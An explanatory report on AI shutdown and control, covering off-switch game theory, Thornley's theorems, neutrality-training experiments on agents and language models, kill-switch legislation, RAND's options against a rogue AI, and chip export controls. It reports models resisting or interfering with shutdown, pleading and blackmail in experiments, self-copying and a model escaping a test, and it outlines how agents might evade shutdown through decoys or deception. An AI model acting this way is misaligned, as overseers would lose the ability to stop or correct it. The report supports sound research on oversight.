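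A more confident robot is harder to stop. If it is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, where *e* is the chance that the person errs. Deferring is better only if that chance is below about 9.5%. At 99% confidence the limit falls to about 2%, and a robot that is certain will not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in general, when the person is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

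This could cause harm if the robot became confident in a mistaken picture of human wishes, because it might then dismiss the person's objection as an error. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that the original proof assumes the robot has a correct model of what the reward might be, and that the robot may not defer without one.

The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* highlights this condition, which Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues raised themselves. If the robot could learn what the person wants in some other way, it might prefer to disable its switch, find out, and only then decide what to do. A household robot might find out by reading its owner's messages.

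### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that the theorem depends on strong assumptions, even if the robot is trying to help. Neth uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10, while asking has an expected value of 18, because Alice will refuse if she doesn't want the hotel.

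If Rob thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still slightly better. Neth then supposes that Rob might mishear Alice's answer. If Rob is equally likely to mishear a yes and a no, an error rate of just over 1.2% makes it better to book without asking. A poor microphone could therefore lead Rob to bypass Alice even if she knows exactly what she wants.

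Neth also questions whether an AI agent would always want to learn what people prefer. The case for deferring resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that pays special attention to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. Designers might want an AI system to be cautious in this way, and many people make decisions like this.

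It is also hard to guarantee that an agent will revise its beliefs correctly. The exact calculations can be too difficult even for a powerful computer, and a sophisticated agent would know that its reasoning might fail. Neth argues that any chance of failure creates some situation in which the agent should refuse to learn. This argument defeats the claim that a helpful agent will always defer, but it gives little indication of how often the agent would refuse, because such situations might be rare.

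### Learning from interruptions

A simpler learning agent may come to avoid being switched off without reasoning about what humans want. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward for each box it delivers, and its operator stops it whenever it goes out in the rain. Because of these interruptions, the robot may learn that going outside leads to fewer deliveries and start staying indoors even in good weather, when the operator would not have stopped it.

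Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in 2016 with "safely interruptible" learning methods. One is Q-learning, which rates each action as if the agent will choose the best available action afterwards, whatever it actually does next. An interruption therefore need not lower the rating of the actions that led to it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a related design, in which a trigger outside the agent's normal policy makes it follow a special interruption policy, and notes that frequent interruptions can hinder exploration. These methods stop interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, but they offer much less protection against an agent that already understands its off switch and plans around it.

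### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks what kind of agent would have a reason to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. In his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and trying changes only the probability of a press. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

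The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two results.
- It does not mind how probability is divided between results that it ranks equally.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

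Thornley's second theorem implies that useful agents will often prefer one outcome to the other, provided that, for any two prospects, they either rank one higher or treat them as exactly equal. For example, an agent that wants to discover facts might find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts within each length, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to manipulate the button.

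Interfering with the button takes time and effort in practice, but a third theorem shows that this deters an agent less as it becomes more patient. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now may give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. Designers could make the agent less patient, but it would then be worse at any work that takes time to produce results.

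These results concern agents that follow the stated rules, and a trained language model may not. They also do not show how far an agent would go to protect itself. Thornley presents them mainly as a guide for engineers, because an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the assumptions.

### Making an agent neutral about time

Thornley wants to drop the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of prospects. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of equal length, where a history is everything that happens to an agent up to its shutdown. The agent would prefer a good ten-minute run to a bad one, but would have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run.

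Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When buying ice cream, for example, he might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, so pistachio can't be exactly as good as both. The proposed agent would never prefer a longer history to a shorter one, or the reverse, however much either was improved.

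Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will not give anything up to change when it is shut down. For example, if the agent collects coins, it will not spend one to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Leave the switch alone | Spend a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Coins if shutdown comes early | 4 | 3 |
| Coins if shutdown comes late | 10 | 9 |
| Chance that shutdown comes late | 50% | 90% |
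| Expected coins | 7 | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser spends the coin to make late shutdown more likely. Thornley's agent ignores how likely early and late shutdown are. Spending the coin would leave it with 3 instead of 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 instead of 10 if it comes late, so it leaves the switch alone. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment.

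Thornley sees neutrality about how long an agent runs as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align the agent with human wishes or to give it a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. A misaligned but neutral agent might still want to make as many paperclips as possible in whatever time it had. It could do harm in that time, but it would not give anything up to get more time. Thornley thinks neutrality may also be easier to teach than good values, because a trainer can see how long a run lasted without judging what people would have wanted.

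Omohundro expected intelligent systems to repair inconsistent preferences so that nobody could exploit them. Critics similarly worry that a series of trades might leave an agent with gaps in its preferences paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to fill the gaps.

### Training agents to choose at random

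Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the proposal in gridworlds, which are small digital mazes. The agent moves one square at a time and collects coins before a scheduled shutdown, which it can delay by stepping on a particular square. In one maze, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the scheduled shutdown, or delay the shutdown and reach a coin worth 4.

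Ordinary training teaches an agent to take the 4 every time. Cullen and colleagues instead gave each agent 32 runs in the same maze and reduced its reward for repeating the same length. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ was 0.9 in the mazes. Dividing by *m* gives the 2 in a short run and the 4 in a long one the same basic reward.

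Suppose an agent has chosen the long run all four times so far. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while switching to the short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent would do well to alternate, but it cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose either length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

The researchers tested the agents on 200 mazes not used in training. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it chooses. "Neutrality" is 1 when an agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. PPO and A2C are two standard learning algorithms.

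| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, PPO | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary reward, A2C | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| Equal-length reward, PPO | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Equal-length reward, A2C | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The new reward made agents far more neutral, although an agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75. These agents collected more of the available coins in unfamiliar mazes but fewer in the mazes they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the agents from memorising particular layouts.

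### Tests on language models

A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written problems, each offering a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the good short run and the good long run on new kinds of task.

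The researchers then gave the models 500 problems of a kind that was not in the training data. As in the example with the coins, one option delayed shutdown, which raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible length. The average probability of choosing that option fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of problems on which it was the most likely answer fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

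The averages are more worrying than the near-zero figures because developers often have a model pick its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A model run that way would still interfere with its shutdown in about a quarter of these problems. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delay had no downside or improved the result for every length. It may have learned to avoid delay in general, which is safer in some ways but differs from the neutrality Thornley's argument describes.

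Qwen came closer to the intended pattern, and its behaviour shows a limit of the design. It favoured delaying shutdown when doing so also improved its score for each length. An agent could therefore copy itself to a faster server to get more done in any given time, even though this would make it harder to stop.

A reader asked about a similar case, in which an agent creates other agents to help it. One of the researchers conceded that the design does not rule this out, but replied that exact copies would also be neutral and that the original would not sacrifice anything to hide them, so people would probably notice. That helps only if hiding the copies requires some sacrifice and people notice in time.

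### Thorstad's case against the design

Thorstad doubts that the problem is hard enough to justify this solution. In Thornley's first theorem, the agent decides whether it would rather be on or off without anyone having asked it to stop. Thorstad argues that what an agent wants when left alone is a poor guide to what it will do when told to stop. His dog, for example, will pick up something disgusting on a walk because it wants to eat it, but will drop it when told to.

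A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, especially if people can say how worried they are. An agent that cares about human wishes may also object to defying the request, even if it doesn't otherwise mind touching the button. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that it is indifferent to interference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a similar step in a version of the off-switch game. The person sends the robot a shutdown command along with preferences about its task, and the design is meant to keep preferences about shutdown independent of preferences about the task.

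A request is only as strong as evidence as the agent's trust in the person who makes it, so Neth's objections apply here too. But Thorstad's point becomes stronger when the stakes are high. If the bad outcome in the off-switch game is −1,000 instead of −20, acting without asking has an expected value of −40.5 even for a robot that is 95% sure its action is good. The robot would do better to switch itself off, however unreliable the person is. This reasoning holds only if the robot counts the catastrophe as a loss.

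Thornley gave two reasons in 2024 for not relying on an agent's reluctance to interfere with its shutdown button. First, a trainer can punish an agent for blocking access to the button, but the agent could also mislead people about its behaviour, persuade another agent to block the button, or build a decoy. Punishing each trick may teach the agent to avoid those tricks without teaching it to leave the button alone. Second, the reluctance may be too weak, so an agent that behaved well in training might still interfere later if it had enough to gain.

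Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore emphatic warnings. He gives the example of his dog, which does not always obey him but will not eat him. He thinks Thornley has shown that perfect obedience is hard to achieve, but is far from showing that an agent would care so little about people.

The behaviour of current models gives some support to both Thornley and Thorstad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved poorly outside the kind of scenario it had trained on, which fits Thornley's worry about narrow lessons. Thorstad's view fits better with the arithmetic trials, where most models readily accepted a clear shutdown request. *The Veto Variable* also cites AI researcher Paul Christiano's more hopeful idea that training which rewards deference may produce a stable tendency to accept correction.

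Thorstad's other complaint is about the safety tax. In the maze with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201, losing almost half of what it could have collected. Both agents would still score 1 for usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

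Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. Thornley argues that an agent can do good work while treating its chance of shutdown as fixed. That is plausible for an office assistant whose employer decides how long it runs. If running out of power counts as shutdown, the loss of usefulness would be greater for a machine that has to keep itself going, such as a remote probe that must save power.

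The language models in these experiments chose between options described in a prompt, which is much easier than stopping in the middle of real work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) sets a harder test by inserting shutdown orders into programming tasks. Some orders cite an emergency or an urgent failure elsewhere, while another is a bare notice from a scheduler. Each carries an operator's signature that the agent can check, so the agent has less reason to treat the order as a trick. If agents treat a request as information, as Thorstad suggests, they should stop more readily when the order gives an urgent reason. The reason should make less difference to an agent that is neutral in Thornley's sense.

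## Can people cut off a system that is already running?

How hard it is to cut off a running AI system depends mostly on where its copies are and who controls the machines they run on. Even if a system has been trained to accept shutdown, people need a way to shut it down that works without its cooperation, in case the training has failed. A single switch can stop every machine in a factory, but Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at UC Berkeley, as saying that for AI such a switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". In June 2026, however, a company cut off two of its most capable models in a single evening.

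### What a switch acts on

People can interrupt an AI system at several points.

| What people cut off | Who controls it | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The user, or whoever runs the scaffolding | The agent's next actions | Other tasks, and programs the agent has already started |
| An account's access | The company that serves the model | All use through that account | The model itself, for everyone else |
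| A server | Its owner, often a cloud company | Every program on that machine | Copies of the model on other servers |
| A data centre | Its operator and its power supplier | Everything on the site | Copies at other sites |
| A network link | The network's operator | Communication across the link | Computing on both sides of it |

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, uses "kill switch" to mean the ability to interrupt an agent's actions. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), he says that whoever deployed the agent can do this by cutting off its computing power. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Switching off Claude Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious code from the outside systems that had installed it.

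Cutting the network link is sometimes better than cutting the power. If the scaffolding runs on a laptop and the model runs in a data centre, the agent stops working as soon as the two lose contact. Leaving a machine on also lets investigators examine the contents of its memory, most of which are lost when the power is cut.

Cutting off a running system is not technically hard when the operator knows which machines to disconnect. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local switch is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

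### The shutdown of June 2026

The clearest real example of such a cutoff was a response to possible misuse, not to a system resisting control. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening and left its other models running.

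*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got access back the next day.

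This shows that a developer can withdraw a model from a huge number of users within hours, including those using it through other companies' clouds, as long as the developer controls access to every copy. The available controls were crude, though, because the government wanted to exclude some users and the company could comply only by excluding all of them. Also, neither model was trying to stay on or had copies on machines that Anthropic didn't know about.

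### Copies that nobody can recall

Developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights. Moonshot could close its Kimi K3.1 Pro service, but it could not shut down the copies that other people have downloaded. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them, which would make new copies harder to get but leave the existing ones working. Stolen weights cause the same problem, and the thief also has a reason to hide where the model is running. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines. These experiments suggest that a system might eventually cause this problem without a thief.

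Papernot compares the hard case to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. People would have to interrupt all of the copies at the same time, device by device, because surviving copies can replace the ones that people remove. If people deleted 990 of 1,000 copies and the remaining 10 doubled in number every day, there would be 1,280 copies after a week.

A large model is harder to hide than a worm, because it needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and the owner of those chips may notice someone else using them. Smaller models, including ones distilled from a large one, could run in many more places. An agent that never copies itself can also be hard to stop. The computer scientist Hussein Abbass, whom RTL Today also quotes, thinks an emergency stop is possible for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control, but much more difficult once AI programs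 have permission to act on other software, files and machines.

### RAND's options for a worldwide emergency

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about a system that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three measures that could have a global effect and might be carried out by one country alone at short notice.

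The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up roughly 50 volts. Vermeer expects large computing facilities to have significant shielding of this kind.

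A single explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to the computers inside buildings. People would then have to fight whatever survived without electricity or telecommunications, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks that if the authorities know which data centres to target, they would do better to cut the power.

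Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the network has no central switch. Vermeer looks at three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can deliver data to. If all the largest "backbone" providers withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might set up routes of its own through smaller networks.
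- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI system could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

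Any of these would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. They would only contain the system, so people would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer's third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of it and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. LeCun claimed in 2019 that a specialised defender with similar computing power would always win. Vermeer is less sure, because a defender restricted enough for people to control might lose to an unrestricted opponent. But he says the defender could have whole data centres at its disposal, while the rogue system would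 have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so preventing such an emergency is extremely important. He assumes a system that can survive without human maintainers and has already spread worldwide, so his conclusion does not apply to ordinary shutdowns. He also assumes that the United States has to act alone and quickly. He thinks it would be more promising for governments and companies to cut off many sites together, under a plan agreed beforehand, than to use a single global measure.

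### The proposals to make switches mandatory

The AI Kill Switch Act mostly concerns systems that still have an identifiable operator. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI announced that one of its models had escaped from a security test. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down those systems. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

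Lieu argues that the government currently has no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". Under the bill, officials would restrict a system first and shut it down only if no lesser measure would work.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the incidents that could trigger an order include a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill defines loss of control as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition is much broader than the International AI Safety Report's because it covers cases in which people can easily regain control. A broad definition lets officials act early, while a system is still easy to stop, but it also relies heavily on their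 judgement of what counts as risky.

It is less clear that the bill would have covered the June 2026 case, although Lieu's office presents it as a remedy for that too. The government was concerned then that users could get round a safeguard, and no one had shown that this had led to any harm. Open weights are another difficulty, because a developer that published a covered model could not shut down other people's copies. Lawmakers would have to either apply the duty only to copies the developer runs, which would leave out the hardest case, copies run by others, or in effect ban the publication of such models.

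The debate intensified in September, when Amodei called for slower development and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested that kill switches might have to be mandatory. Two days after Clark's remarks, on 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Kennedy said that the companies, not the government, would be responsible for using it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

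Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's question is a good reason to define "advanced" carefully, but it is a weaker objection to a duty that covers only the most powerful models. His objection stopped the shortcut but did not formally defeat the bill. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote on the bill or on two other Senate AI bills.

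The House bill was still in committee in mid-September. It had not passed by late November, but its prospects may have improved because House Democrats had chosen Lieu to chair their caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the last weeks before newly elected members take their seats.

The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The full quotation in Hale's headline refers to superintelligences "created in the US", which points to a weakness of any national switch. Britain could order a data centre in Slough to close, but not one in Virginia. This is at least as much a reason for international agreement as a reason not to have a switch at home.

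### Noticing the danger in time

An off switch is useful only if people know when to use it. *Infinite Potential*, by RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could choose a response. If a foreign government had been using the agents, closing American data centres might have been the wrong move.

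Automatic monitors can help, but false alarms limit what people can safely let them do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs a million agent tasks a day and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones will usually catch the dangerous task, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. It is practical to pause that many tasks for a person to check, but not to close a data centre after every alarm, so larger shutdowns will normally have to wait for human judgement.

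That judgement takes time. The runs that led to the break-ins at outside companies lasted 10 to 34 hours, which could be less time than three senior officials need to meet and agree on an order. Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. He thinks of the switch as a set of ways to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. An engineer on a night shift would need to know which of these steps they could take without asking anyone, and would need some assurance that they would keep their job after a false alarm.

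### Persuasion by the system

The system might also influence the person who can shut it off. Models have already tried pleading and blackmail in experiments. The staff in those tests were fictional, so the results don't show that real people would give in. However, some people have grown attached to AI systems and would need less persuading.

The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, told CNN in September that a kill switch would not work in the long run. That seems right for a system that can outthink its operators and talk to them freely, because it can mislead the people who control the switch. Operators could make persuasion harder by giving the decision to someone who never communicates with the system, or by setting the conditions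 for a shutdown in advance. A system that could deceive the monitors might still get around both safeguards.

The switch could instead be automatic. Nitzberg suggests chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, so they would shut down if people did nothing.

### What it costs to stop

The more people rely on an AI system, the more harm they do by switching it off. Papernot expects that cutting off computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch because it would also stop legitimate services in businesses, public offices and hospitals. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, considers this dependence a more concrete danger than an AI system with a will of its own, and worries that talk of kill switches encourages people to imagine such a system. But dependence also makes that second danger worse, because a system that seeks to stay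 on would need to do less to avoid being shut down if its operators could not turn it off without serious harm.

Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $50 million, and carrying on has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the cost of the shutdown. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, so it saves money by carrying on.

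Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. In this example, a company liable for the whole $200 million would stop. Liability would work less well for a disaster whose damages the company could not pay. And if a shutdown also cost customers $300 million, the total cost of stopping would exceed the expected damage, so even a company that cared about everyone's losses equally would have reason to carry on. If hospitals and businesses kept a substitute ready, a shutdown would cost them less and the switch would be easier to use.

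Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network and a supporter of the House bill, says developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. This is a plausible reason to build a shutdown switch, since customers like to know it is there, but a much weaker reason to use one, because those customers would lose the service.

Anthropic's response to a government order in June 2026 is a partial test of Vermeer's claim. The company switched off two new models even though it disagreed with the government's reasons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, that it had just filed confidentially to go public, and that the order might deter investors. Because the company was obeying the law, the case shows only that an order can overcome bad incentives.

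On 30 November, without an order, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This counts against any claim that companies will never give up sales for the sake of safety. But the decision was much easier than the one Vermeer has in mind, because nobody depends on an unreleased model and Anthropic could go on selling Fable 5.2, which it had released three weeks earlier. A stronger counterexample would be a company that withdrew a profitable model from its customers, without an order, because of a danger it had found itself.

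## Can control of chips prevent dangerous training and deployment?

Limits on chips could work earlier than an off switch, by keeping someone from training a dangerous model. Chips that need regular permission to run could also stop undiscovered copies of a system.

### Why chips are a point of control

Chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, whereas algorithms, data and trained models are information that people can easily copy. Few companies can make the best chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a small number of allied countries. Only a few governments would therefore have to agree for every new cutting-edge chip to have a particular control built in.

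Large training runs also need many chips. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of them. That many chips use about as much electricity as a small town, which makes them hard to hide.

Governments can limit who gets chips, where the chips are, or what people do with them. Export bans limit supply and need no new technology, but they do little to control a chip once a buyer has it. Location checks can show that a chip has left the country it was meant for. Limits on use could stop a chip from running without a licence or from being used in a very large training run.

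### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, because prosecutors and journalists have uncovered just over ten schemes and nobody knows how many they missed.

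Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that smuggling is easy because American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, and each chip may change hands several times before it reaches the user, giving smugglers several chances to divert it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the main designer of the chips, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

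Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. The trackers can expose a smuggling route, but a smuggler who finds one can throw it away and keep the chips.

A company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule intended to stop people from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies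 with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying customers whose headquarters are in the United States.

The rule closes an obvious gap, but enforcing it requires finding out who a data centre's customers are, and shell companies can hide that. It also aims to hold back a rival country, not to prevent an AI takeover. An American company could train a misaligned model on American chips without breaking any of these export rules. For takeover risk, the main lesson from the rules so far is that chips are hard to track once sold.

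### Checking where a chip is

A chip's location can be checked by timing its replies:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

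No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before a chip replies limits how far away it can be. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 30 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler in Beijing could delay a chip's reply but could not make it arrive fast enough to seem to come from Singapore.

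A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be busy. The method is also imprecise. A circle 1,000 kilometres in radius can include several countries, so inspectors would need servers close to the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds the method less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. The institute estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

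Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software. They judged only physical inspections and signal timing to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing still has serious limitations, and that inspections would be useful for following up suspicious results.

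One weakness of location verification is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and put it in another machine, which could then stay in Singapore and answer for a chip in Beijing. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, which is promising but weak evidence of how well it would work with hundreds of thousands of chips.

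A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It concludes that location data would mean little without extensive checks and international cooperation, and that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. It is right about the limits of location data, but they are a reason to combine location checks with customer records rather than abandon them. Its claim about feasibility is harder to maintain now that CSET has found a workable method and Nvidia sells tools for monitoring its own chips.

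### Licences that expire and signals that keep a chip running

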